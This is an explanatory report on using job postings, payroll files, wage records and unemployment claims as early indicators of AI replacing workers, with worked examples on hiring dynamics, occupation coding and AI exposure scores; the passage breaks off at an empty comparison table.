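# Administrative labor data as a leading indicator of frontier AI diffusion

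## What the records are and what they could show

Administrative labor data are records that employers and governments create while they run payrolls, collect taxes or pay benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* distinguishes these data from surveys because they are collected for a practical purpose, and any statistical use comes later. For example, a state needs to know what each employer paid each worker in order to charge the right unemployment tax. Several years of those records also give a history of who worked where.

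Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been searching administrative labor records for the effects of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) on jobs. They are interested in both the effects and their timing. When an AI system begins to do the work of customer service representatives, for example, employers may hire fewer of them, cut their pay or dismiss some, and each decision leaves a record. If these changes appear in the records early enough and can be distinguished from everything else that happens in a labor market, they could show that AI has begun to replace workers in an occupation before test scores or company statements make it clear.

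Any such replacement is still small next to the whole economy. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment but may account for part of the trouble recent US graduates have had finding work. While the effects are this small, an early warning is most useful but also hardest to tell from noise.

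### Diffusion, substitution and timing

Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first demonstration to routine use in workplaces. Substitution is the narrower case in which AI does work for which an employer would otherwise have hired or kept a person. AI can diffuse widely with little substitution. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that 41% of firms in Denmark use AI, the highest share in the European Union. But *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that two years of very fast adoption in Denmark had changed how people did their jobs but not what they earned. SIEPR reports that about 20% of US firms use AI by the Census Bureau's count, but only 5% of firms report any effect on their employment, and as many of those have grown as have shrunk. The number of firms that buy AI tools is therefore a poor measure of how many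 people the tools have replaced.

A leading indicator moves before the outcome it is used to predict, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it, so the same data can lead one outcome and lag another. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* that state agencies and forecasters treat unemployment insurance claims as a leading indicator of the general labor market. The same claims would be a lagging indicator of the substitution of AI for workers if employers stopped hiring a year before they dismissed anyone.

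### Two kinds of lead

A record could be early in either of two senses, and evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

Administrative records could most easily lead national statistics. A payroll file may show a change in employment sooner than a government survey, depending on publication delays, or in finer detail. The detail matters because substitution is likely to start in small groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll data, argues that the main official sources either collect no information on the groups of interest or cannot measure them precisely. One of these sources is the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the study's own data, so employers could almost stop recruiting young people in a few occupations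 with little change in total employment. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the government's monthly count of hires and departures, gives figures by industry but not by occupation.

It is harder to get a signal from the records before one appears in benchmarks or company claims. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which developers test AI systems. A model has to be able to do a task before a firm can buy it for that purpose, and the firm has to reorganize its work around the tool before it needs fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI scores on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. No payroll series could have shown earlier than those scores that models had become much better at writing software. But the scores were not evidence that programmers were losing work, and SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations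 was still growing in 2026, though more slowly. The comparison between the records and benchmarks is therefore about when each would first have given a careful observer good reason to believe that AI was replacing people in a particular occupation.

Company statements address that question more directly but less reliably. SIEPR quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%, but a forecast cannot show when a change began. Layoffs that companies blame on AI have actually happened, but the brief gives reasons to doubt the stated cause. Some firms want to free up cash for AI investment, and others hired too many people during the pandemic. Company statements can also mislead by omission, because firms can leave junior posts unfilled without announcing it.

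Records might well come first in that last case. They might also come first if employers held back on hiring because they expected better tools soon. AI would not yet be doing the work then, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it had replaced workers.

### The four sources

| Source | Who creates it | Whom it covers | Does it record occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Employers write the advertisements; data firms such as Lightcast collect them | No workers, only vacancies that employers advertise online | Yes; the data firm assigns it |
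| Payroll records | Payroll processors such as ADP | Employees of the processor's client firms | Usually, by way of the job title |
| Matched employer-employee records | Employers file wage reports with state agencies; the Census Bureau links them | Nearly all US wage and salary workers | Not in the standard US files |
| Unemployment claims | Workers who apply to a state agency | People who lost a job through no fault of their own, qualify, and file | In California, yes; the claimant chooses it |

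Job postings are private data rather than administrative records, since no payroll, tax or benefit system produces them. An employer who advertises has no duty to hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may lead employers to post more vacancies that they have little intention of filling. Postings still belong beside the other three because an advertisement usually comes before a hire and because they supply the occupational detail that official vacancy figures lack. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses that detail to divide each industry's JOLTS vacancies among occupations, according to the mix in Lightcast's advertisements for the same industry and month.

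Payroll records come closest to a running count of who holds which job. ADP handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million US workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million of those workers month by month. ADP maps job titles to the government's occupation codes. Titles are missing for roughly 30% of the sample, so where they can, the economists use a code from another month of the same worker's history. The data cover only ADP's customers, which skew toward larger firms.

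Matched employer-employee records link workers to their employers over time. The US version starts from the wage reports that employers must file every quarter. It is by far the broadest of the four sources, because state unemployment insurance laws cover about 96% of the civilian wage and salary labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program*. The agency explains that self-employed people are not covered and federal workers come under a separate program. The weakness is that each report contains little information. The codebook for the Census Bureau's *Employment History Files*, the core tables of the linked data, lists identifiers for the worker and the employer, quarterly earnings and a few technical flags, but no field for occupation or the reason a job ended. A researcher can see that someone stopped earning wages at a software company, but not whether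 that person was a programmer or a receptionist, or whether they resigned.

Several states now ask employers for additional data. *The Case for Enhanced Wage Records*, from the Washington think tank the Niskanen Center, mentions occupation, work location and hours among the additions. Denmark is further ahead, with registers that record employment, hires, separations and wages at each firm every month. Bonin and colleagues can also break their results down by type of occupation.

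An initial claim is a new or reopened application for unemployment insurance. In California, claimants pick their previous occupation from a drop-down menu, and Hyman and colleagues assign that occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or is doing. The California Employment Development Department publishes the resulting tracker every month in *AI and the Labor Market* as a source of early signs of possible AI-induced job loss. Claims leave out people who find another job quickly, the self-employed, and people who have not worked long enough to qualify. The last group includes many new entrants to the labor market, who are the first to suffer when employers hire less.

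### Why hiring can fall before anyone loses a job

Let N(t) be the number of people who work in an occupation at the start of month t. Let s be the separation rate, the share of them who leave their employers during the month for any reason, and let H be the number of people whom employers hire in that month. Then

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 − s) + H

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports that 3.2% of US employees left their employers in July 2026: 1.9% quit, 1.0% were laid off or otherwise discharged, and the rest retired, died, became disabled or moved to another site of the same firm. Employers hired at the same 3.2% rate. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that by October the hiring rate was 3.4% and the layoff rate was still 1%.

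If 3% of the workers in an occupation of 1,000 leave each month, employers must hire 30 people a month to keep headcount steady. If employers then adopt an AI tool and hire only 20 a month, headcount falls to 990 after one month (1,000 × 0.97 + 20), about 971 after three, 944 after six and 898 after twelve. About a tenth of the jobs disappear within a year without any layoffs caused by AI, so AI adds no claims for unemployment insurance. If a third of ordinary departures are layoffs, as in the national figures, claims from the occupation would fall slightly, because fewer people would be left to lay off.

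The decline slows over time, since 3% of a smaller workforce is fewer people. It ends when departures equal the new level of hiring, at H/s = 20/0.03, or about 667 workers, and it takes almost two years to get halfway there. Employment falls more slowly in occupations where people seldom leave. The July separation rate was 4.0% in professional and business services and 1.6% in finance and insurance. If employers in both cut hiring to a third below replacement level, 1,000 jobs would shrink in a year to about 871 in professional and business services and about 941 in finance and insurance. Hiring would fall by a third immediately in both.

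Departures may fall as well, because people who find few openings elsewhere stay where they are. Here is the same cut in hiring, from 30 to 20 a month, at three separation rates:

| Months after the cut | 3% leave each month | 2.5% leave | 2% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 971 | 985 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 944 | 972 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 898 | 948 | 1,000 |

At 2.5%, headcount falls about half as much after a year, and at 2% it doesn't change. Something similar has happened at US employers since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring and separation rates have both fallen, for every age group and at every level of AI exposure.

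The pattern in the last column can also occur without any AI. If only 20 people leave, an employer who just replaces leavers will hire 20, a third fewer than before, because quits fell by a third. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution more generally that hiring and exits partly depend on each other. A fall in hiring is hard to read as substitution unless it is larger than the fall in departures, and even then a recession or a rise in interest rates could have caused it.

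Hiring rates can also mislead because they are hires divided by employment, so they rise if employment shrinks while hires stay constant. In the first column, the rate drops at once from 3% to 2% and then climbs, because 20 hires are 2.2% of 898 workers and 3% of 667. Someone who watched only the rate would eventually conclude that hiring had recovered, although employers were still hiring 20 people a month instead of 30. Tucker (2026) found this pattern in the linked US records in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most AI-exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, which Tucker attributes to the smaller employment base.

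Employers have reasons to cut hiring before they lay anyone off. Leaving a post unfilled requires no severance pay, and an employer who is unsure how good an AI tool is can fill the post later. SIEPR cites human resources executives who see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in hiring that did not happen. Ahn and Carollo find in household survey data that job-finding rates have dropped more for workers in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, while job-loss rates differ little between the groups. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues estimate that employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 fell about 8% below its earlier trend over two years, through reduced hiring.

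California is a partial exception. Hyman and colleagues find that claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026. They caution that technology companies were also cutting staff hired during the remote-work boom, so the early part of that rise may have little to do with AI. The later part is harder to explain that way, which is a reason to watch claims even if hiring usually changes first.

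### When a capable tool raises employment

H can also go up. If a tool raises each worker's output by 25%, the same output needs only 80% of the workforce. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, and if employers pass the saving on, customers buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, where labor is the only cost, the whole saving goes to customers and ε is constant, employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(ε − 1). It falls by about 11% if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by about 12% if ε is 1.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is.

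Headcount records only the net result of jobs lost and gained. An accounting firm whose software now reconciles the books may hire more accountants because it can afford to serve smaller clients, and its payroll file will show growth in an occupation in which AI now does much of the work. Ahn and Carollo use a framework from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates the jobs a technology displaces from the labor demand it creates by raising productivity and the new tasks it creates for people. They note that the losses may arrive faster than the new jobs, in which case an early fall in hiring would overstate the eventual harm to employment.

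Some US evidence points toward growth. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers, an occupation highly exposed to AI, grew faster than those for other occupations over the past year. It also cites a study by the expense-management company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI expanded employment by 10% over the following two years. This is the opposite of the Danish result, and the two are hard to reconcile. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and companies that are already growing may have more money to spend on AI. The Danish study by Bonin and colleagues handles this problem better because it compares adopters with non-adopters of similar size in the same industry, after removing each firm's earlier trend. It still cannot rule out every other difference between the two groups.

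Irwin reports that job openings also rose in October 2026, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. The national hiring rate did not change that month. The openings are counted by industry, so they don't show whether the new vacancies were for analysts and programmers or for people whose work AI hardly affects.

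## How jobs are coded and scored for exposure to AI

Each job needs an occupation code so that vacancies for analysts can be separated from vacancies for receptionists. Each code then needs an exposure score to identify the occupations AI might affect. A mistake at either step carries through to every later comparison, even if the underlying payroll or tax records are good.

### From job title to exposure group

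ADP's research team keeps a list of more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "Plant documentation control specialist". Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the team assigns an occupation code to each title, using job descriptions, industry and location. The codes come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the federal list of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that the White House's Office of Management and Budget makes the final decisions about the list and requires federal agencies to use it when they publish statistics on occupations. A detailed code has six digits, and the first two give the broad field. In the 2010 edition, 15 covers computer and mathematical occupations and 15-1131 covers computer programmers.

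The occupation code links to a list of tasks in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people do at work. According to Hyman and colleagues, the lists are based on recurring surveys in which job holders and occupational experts rate each task's importance, and trained analysts review the answers. Researchers then estimate how much AI could help with each task, or count how often people already use AI for it. They average these figures into one score for the occupation and sort the occupations into groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use five groups, or quintiles. Hyman and colleagues call a California claim highly exposed if its score is in the top quarter.

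The coding and scoring do not depend on the individual employer, so a bookkeeper whose firm has banned AI gets the same score as one whose firm uses it on every ledger.

### The beta score

The standard score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Hyman and colleagues report that human annotators rated the tasks and ChatGPT's assessment broke ties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the version based on GPT-4's ratings.

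If r is a task's rating and w its importance, the occupation's score, called beta, is

β = Σ(w × r) / Σw

Here is the calculation for an invented occupation, an insurance claims coordinator with ten tasks:

| Task | Importance (1–5) | Rating | Importance × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Summarize case notes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Translate correspondence | 2 | 1 | 2 |
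| Check coverage in the policy database | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Enter claims in the firm's system | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Calculate payments | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Schedule inspections | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Inspect damaged property | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meet upset customers in person | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Train new staff on site | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 19 |

Beta is 19/40, or 0.475. In the California data, the top quarter of claims starts at a score of 0.49, so this occupation would just miss the highly exposed group. It would qualify if a rater decided that a language model could schedule inspections without extra software, which would raise the score to 20.5/40, or about 0.51. It would also qualify if the researcher ignored the importance ratings and took a plain average, which is 0.50.

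The half credit for tasks that need extra software matters more than either of those choices. With no credit for these tasks, the score would be 11/40, or about 0.28, and with full credit it would be 27/40, or about 0.68. The 0.5 is an assumption about how much of that software firms have built. It was a reasonable middle value for 2023, but it is probably too low now for occupations in which AI agents work directly in the firm's own systems.

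Beta measures time saved, not jobs lost, so the score is the same whether coordinators use that time to handle more claims or the insurer hires fewer coordinators.

### Scores based on actual use

For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic instead classifies samples of conversations with its model Claude by the O*NET task they involve. A task's usage score is its share of the conversations. If several occupations share a task, the method divides the score equally among them, then adds up the scores within each occupation. Suppose a claims coordinator's tasks include letters to customers, which account for 0.30% of conversations, case summaries, which account for 0.20%, and translation, which accounts for 0.10% and is shared with one other occupation. The claims coordinator then scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05, or 0.55%.

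Hyman and colleagues list both scores for the ten occupations with the highest potential exposure. Five of them show how different the results can be:

| Occupation | Potential exposure (beta) | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 100.0% | 0.36% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |

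A low usage score can mean that AI isn't changing the occupation, or that employers are automating the work with another product. For example, if a call center replaces its operators with a voice system, that change doesn't appear in Claude's conversations. The scores are shares of a total, so heavy use by software developers also lowers the scores of other occupations. The index doesn't record the user's occupation either. Hyman and colleagues' description of the method implies that a marketing manager who has Claude write a script adds to the programmers' score.

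The index also separates automating uses from assisting ones, which Anthropic calls "automative" and "augmentative". Claude classifies a conversation as automating if the user hands over a whole task or only passes back results such as error messages, and as assisting if the user refines a draft with Claude, learns something or asks for a check. It can also answer "none of the above". This split comes closer to measuring substitution than beta does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell in jobs with higher automating scores but not in jobs with higher assisting scores.

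Still, delegating a task to Claude doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, since a programmer who delegates a whole function may spend the saved hour on another one. The assisting score also has a measurement problem. In the two lowest assisting quintiles, the average occupation accounts for only 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, so comparing the lowest groups with the highest partly compares occupations that use AI with occupations that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after dropping the occupations with low use.

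Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, published a newer measure in March 2026 that combines the two kinds of score. According to Hyman and colleagues, who tested it on the California claims, it counts the part of potential exposure that people have realized in practice. It also adds data on business use of Claude, which the first release of the index lacked. As a simplified example, the claims coordinator's beta was 19/40, but if people use AI for the letters, summaries and translations and nobody has connected it to the insurer's database, only 11/40 has been realized.

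Realized exposure is much lower than potential exposure across California's claims. The top quarter starts at 0.096 on the new measure of realized exposure, compared with 0.49 on beta, and the bottom quarter scores exactly zero on the new measure. The new measure should be better than beta at finding occupations where AI could already be replacing workers. It may be worse at early warning, because it counts an occupation as exposed only after AI use there has become common.

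Updating scores based on use creates a further problem. If a researcher groups occupations by AI use in 2026 and then compares their employment since 2022, some occupations will be in the high-exposure group because of what happened in between. Fixing the groups before the study period avoids this but leaves them out of date. Running the analysis with both old and new groups would show how much the update alone changes the result.

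### The comparison most studies share

Once the groups exist, most studies ask how much worse employment in high-exposure occupations has done than in low-exposure ones since a base month. The usual base is November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Let H(t) and L(t) be employment in the two groups in month t, with month 0 as the base. The gap is

G(t) = H(t)/H(0) − L(t)/L(0)

If employment has fallen to 90% of its base level in the high group and risen to 105% in the low group, the gap is −15 percentage points. Some authors report a ratio instead. Here the ratio is 0.90/1.05, or about 0.857, so employment in the high group is about 14% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the low group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the ratio for their headline result.

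A long difference puts this comparison into a regression with two dates, a base month and an end month. For each occupation o,

[N(o,T) − N(o,0)] / N(o,0) = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + cX + e

N(o,T) is employment in the end month. Each of Q₂ to Q₅ equals 1 if the occupation is in that exposure quintile and 0 if not, so a is the average change in the least exposed quintile and b₅ is the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles. X stands for other characteristics of the occupation, such as the share of workers with a college degree, and e is the part of the change that the regression doesn't explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give larger occupations more weight and run the regression separately for each age group.

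An event study estimates the gap for every month, before and after the base month. One way to get it is to move the end month of the long difference forward one month at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also run a version within firms:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = A(f,q) + B(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y is the number of workers in firm f and exposure quintile q in month t, and E means the expected value. A(f,q) accounts for how many people the firm normally employs in that quintile, and B(f,t) accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a lost contract. γ(q,t) is the change in quintile q beyond the change in the least exposed quintile. It is set to zero for the least exposed quintile in every month and for every quintile in November 2022. The estimates come from a Poisson regression, a method for counts, because many firms have no young workers in some quintiles and zero has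 no logarithm. If one quintile has fallen to 90% of its base and the least exposed has grown to 105%, γ is log(0.90/1.05), or about −0.154, which is the same 14% shortfall.

The event study is more useful than the long difference for a warning system because it produces a new estimate each month and shows whether the gap existed before AI could have caused it. If γ was already drifting in 2019, something other than AI was causing the two groups to diverge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find different trends before ChatGPT, mainly around the pandemic. A long difference alone doesn't show these earlier trends, and an unusual base month can distort the estimate.

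Both methods measure change in one group relative to another, which can exaggerate a loss. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 workers and 50 people move from high-exposure to low-exposure jobs. The high-exposure group is now at 95% of its starting size and the low-exposure group is at 105%, so the gap is −10 points, although nobody is out of work and only 5% of the high-exposure group has moved. If AI reduces hiring in both groups, the gap understates the loss because it leaves out any decline they share.

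### Where the coding goes wrong

Job titles are missing for about 30% of ADP's sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill these gaps with the worker's most recent earlier occupation code or, if there is none, the next later one. They say this choice does not drive their findings, but it does affect the size of the decline. In June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile was 8% below its November 2022 level without any filling, 7% below with earlier codes only, and 12% below with both, as in the published version. Using later codes also means that past figures can change, because a worker without a title in June may get one in July.

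Wrong job codes usually hide part of a real effect rather than create a false one. Suppose employment fell by 20% in high-exposure jobs and did not change in low-exposure jobs, but a fifth of the workers in each group were coded into the other. If the groups are equally large, measured employment falls by 16% in the high-exposure group (0.8 × 20) and by 4% in the low-exposure group (0.2 × 20), so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Errors that differ between the groups or change over time are more serious because they can create a false trend.

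Many codes also come from an old edition of the list. ADP uses 2010 codes, while the beta scores use the 2018 edition, so researchers need a crosswalk, a table that matches codes across editions. Between two versions of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their crosswalk and began filling in missing codes. The overall pattern held, but they found the within-firm estimates more sensitive to the changes.

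California's claims need a longer crosswalk because the state codes them with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the Labor Department's predecessor to O*NET. Hyman and colleagues link each three-digit code to the matching SOC occupations and average their scores, weighted by California employment in May 2021. One code, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations", includes statistical assistants, who score 0.891, bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.802, and stock clerks, who score 0.182. The average is 0.533, so every claim under this code counts as highly exposed, including those from stock clerks, who make up about a fifth of the weight.

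Claimants choose their own code from a menu, so the code also depends on how they see their jobs. Someone who spent half the week on invoices and half in the stockroom could reasonably pick an office code or a warehouse code. An employer's payroll department would probably choose more consistently.

Most US wage records do not list the worker's occupation. However, Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the linked federal files show each worker's industry. Researchers can score the industry's exposure instead, usually by averaging the scores of its occupations. Every worker in an industry then gets the same score, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed and a programmer at a hospital does not.

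New jobs may not have a code. *AI will have a major impact on labor markets*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the app developers and Uber drivers who followed the 2007 iPhone as examples of work that fit no existing category. Coders still have to assign these workers to an existing code. If a bank renames its data analysts "AI specialists" and ADP's list puts the new title under a different code, the records show a fall in one occupation and growth in another, even though the same people are doing the same work.

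A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. An accountant who used to prepare reconciliations and now checks those prepared by AI has the same occupation code, and the old task list still produces the same exposure score. Surveys that ask workers about their tasks can detect such changes. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used British surveys of this kind in *Nine Raters, One Index* and found that average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24. Almost all of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations, and very little from changes within jobs. This gives some support to studies that treat an occupation's tasks as fixed, but the second survey ended only about a year after ChatGPT's release, too early to capture much change due to AI.

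### Programmers and developers

Computer programmers and software developers show how much an occupation's decline can depend on how jobs are classified. The SOC treats them as separate occupations. Programmers write, change and test code, often to other people's specifications, while developers also design the software. At many firms one person does both, so the occupation code depends on the job title. AI coding tools make the two jobs even harder to tell apart because they write more of the code and leave people to specify and review the work.

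Suppose the records show 120,000 programmers and 1.6 million developers. These figures are invented, but developers do far outnumber programmers. The programmer count then falls by 30,000, either because employers retitle those workers as developers or because the workers leave and nobody replaces them.

| | At the start | Employers retitle 30,000 | 30,000 leave, no replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
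| Programmers | 120,000 | 90,000 (−25%) | 90,000 (−25%) |
| Developers | 1,600,000 | 1,630,000 (+1.9%) | 1,600,000 (0%) |
| Both together | 1,720,000 | 1,720,000 (0%) | 1,690,000 (−1.7%) |

The number of programmers falls by 25% in both cases. The combined total of programmers and developers differs by only 1.7%, which ordinary growth in demand for software could easily hide. A fall in the programmer count is therefore weak evidence of substitution unless the developer count stays flat, and even a flat total could hide losses offset by growth elsewhere.

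Monthly payroll data can help because they follow individuals. If the same worker is at the same employer under a new title a month later, the change is a relabeling. Broad exposure groups also help, because both occupations are highly exposed and a move between them stays within the high group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same gap when they exclude computer occupations, so their result does not depend on the boundary between the two occupations, although claims about AI's effect on coders do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects generative AI to have a mixed effect on computer occupations, so a report about "programmers" and one about "software jobs" can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

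### How far the scores disagree

Scores meant to measure roughly the same thing agree only moderately. Hyman and colleagues find a correlation of 0.55 between potential exposure and Claude use. It rises to 0.63 when usage is measured as the share of an occupation's tasks with any Claude use. The scores differ partly because AI can be capable of work that nobody uses it for.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on more basic properties, such as how much training data exists and how much a task depends on know-how that is hard to write down. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the ratings of different reasoning models correlate with one another at more than 0.8. Two indices that predate current language models, one based on patent text and the other on AI benchmarks, correlate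 with each other at only 0.31. Schaal takes the newer figures as support for using AI models as raters, but the correlations would also be high if the models shared the same blind spots.

Henseke and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much exposure scores depend on the rater. They gave nine AI models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupational group, and weighted the ratings by what British workers said about their own jobs. They set the cutoff for a useful time saving at 25%, compared with 50% in Eloundou and colleagues' work. The models broadly agreed on the order of jobs, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but their scores differed widely in level. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. Any claim that a certain percentage of jobs is "highly exposed" therefore depends heavily on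 which model did the rating, so a monitoring system should use ranks.

Repeating the ratings with the same model hardly changed the ranking. Switching to a newer model from the same company changed it as much as switching to another company's model. A tracker that updated its scores every year with the latest model could therefore show a new trend even if the labor market had not changed.

Henseke and colleagues then tested how the disagreement between raters affected two labor market estimates. Pay in highly exposed occupations fell relative to pay elsewhere after 2022 under all nine raters, though the decline had started before ChatGPT. Differences between raters accounted for about 5% of the uncertainty in that estimate. Online job advertisements for exposed occupations also initially showed a relative fall under all nine raters. After the researchers allowed jobs suited to remote work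 to follow their own path over time, the estimates showed a significant rise under seven raters and a small fall under two, and differences between raters accounted for 98% of the uncertainty.

That last figure reflects the size of the vacancy data, which leaves almost no ordinary sampling error. Payroll and tax files are large too, so the usual margin of error can look reassuringly small while leaving out the uncertainty from the choice of rater. This matters less for regressions that treat each occupation as one observation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' long difference does with about 600 occupations, and their results for young workers hold up across five other exposure measures. But an estimate based on only one set of scores should have a wider margin of error than the one reported.

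The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, introduced categories that compare occupations by both theoretical and observed exposure to AI. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the agency used three theoretical measures and two usage measures, from Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and put 206 occupations in the top category. Combining measures should reduce the influence of any one of them, but it can't remove an error they all share.

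The top exposure category includes both web developers and customer service representatives. In the same release, the agency projects that employment from 2025 to 2035 will grow by 7.3% in computer and mathematical occupations, about twice the rate for all jobs, and shrink by 4.0% in office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives. A high exposure rating evidently does not determine whether the agency projects growth or decline.

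### Better codes and better records

Federal agencies are due to start using the next edition of the SOC in 2028. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the Office of Management and Budget asked for comments in June 2024 and planned to keep the existing classification principles. The schedule gave no date for a second notice with recommended changes, but the final structure should follow in 2027. Occupations that AI has created since 2022 will therefore have no official code of their own until more than five years after ChatGPT's release. The new edition will also require another crosswalk, in the middle of the period that researchers most want to follow. Agencies could limit the disruption by coding the same jobs under both editions for a year or so.

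The task lists may also change. According to the career counselors' association NCDA, the Labor Department asked in June 2026 for ideas on modernizing O*NET. More frequent task surveys would help catch jobs whose tasks change while their titles stay the same, but each update would also change the exposure scores.

Adding occupation to wage records would do more for early detection than either of these changes. The Niskanen Center reports that most states still don't ask employers for it. The reporting system already exists. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* notes that the federal government already uses state wage records to produce the official quarterly count of jobs and to correct the monthly payroll survey.

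A group of senators suggested that JOLTS, the monthly survey of hires and departures, ask about the occupations and wages of people who join or leave employers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* recommends that the government prioritize fuller wage records instead. Wage records are better for detail, because the JOLTS sample, which Beech puts at roughly 16,000 establishments, is too small to follow hiring in single occupations, let alone among young workers in them. JOLTS is faster, because it is monthly, while the linked wage files come out four to six months late.

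A job title on a wage record would still need an occupation code, and an employer's title for a worker may give little information about the work. If each state collected titles in its own format and coded them by its own rules, researchers would have to solve the crosswalk problem separately for each state. A shared list of titles, like the one ADP keeps for its clients, would avoid most of that work.

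## What job postings show

How much job postings reveal about hiring depends on how a data firm turns millions of web pages into a count.

### From web page to index

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports that Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites, including company career pages and job boards. Some of these sites copy advertisements from others, so one vacancy can appear many times.

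Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, looked for duplicates among 752.6 million advertisements they collected from China's five leading recruitment platforms. They removed formatting, numbering and punctuation, then matched identical texts, which left 116 million distinct descriptions. Exact matching misses copies that a job board has shortened, while a looser rule can merge different vacancies.

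Researchers must decide whether to count duplicate postings. A courier company that posts the same ad in thirty cities probably wants at least thirty couriers, but a staffing agency that posts the same ad every week may want only one worker. Chen and colleagues count every posting and describe the total as advertised demand rather than a number of vacancies.

Researchers also need to assign each posting an occupation. Job titles are a poor guide because employers fill them with perks and slogans. When Chen and colleagues had six leading AI models supply official occupation codes from memory, the models got 80–100% of the titles wrong. Chen's team instead matched each platform's own job categories to a standard list once, then gave every advertisement the code for its category. Lightcast gives each US posting an O*NET occupation code and an industry code.

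The job site Indeed publishes an index of job postings instead of a count. *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a page in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that the index compares a seven-day average of postings with the level on February 1, 2020, which equals 100. A reading of 72 means that postings are 28% below the 2020 level. The index doesn't show whether one occupation has more postings than another.

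Indeed removes seasonal swings from its job postings index using patterns from 2017 to 2019. If retailers have since moved their holiday recruiting from October to September, the index will rise every September and fall every October with no change in demand. Indeed has also changed its method and recalculated the whole series. FRED's *Customer Service Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* warns that the revised figures may differ significantly from the original ones. Testing whether the index gave an early warning therefore requires the figures that were available at the time.

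| | Lightcast | Indeed index |
|---|---|---|
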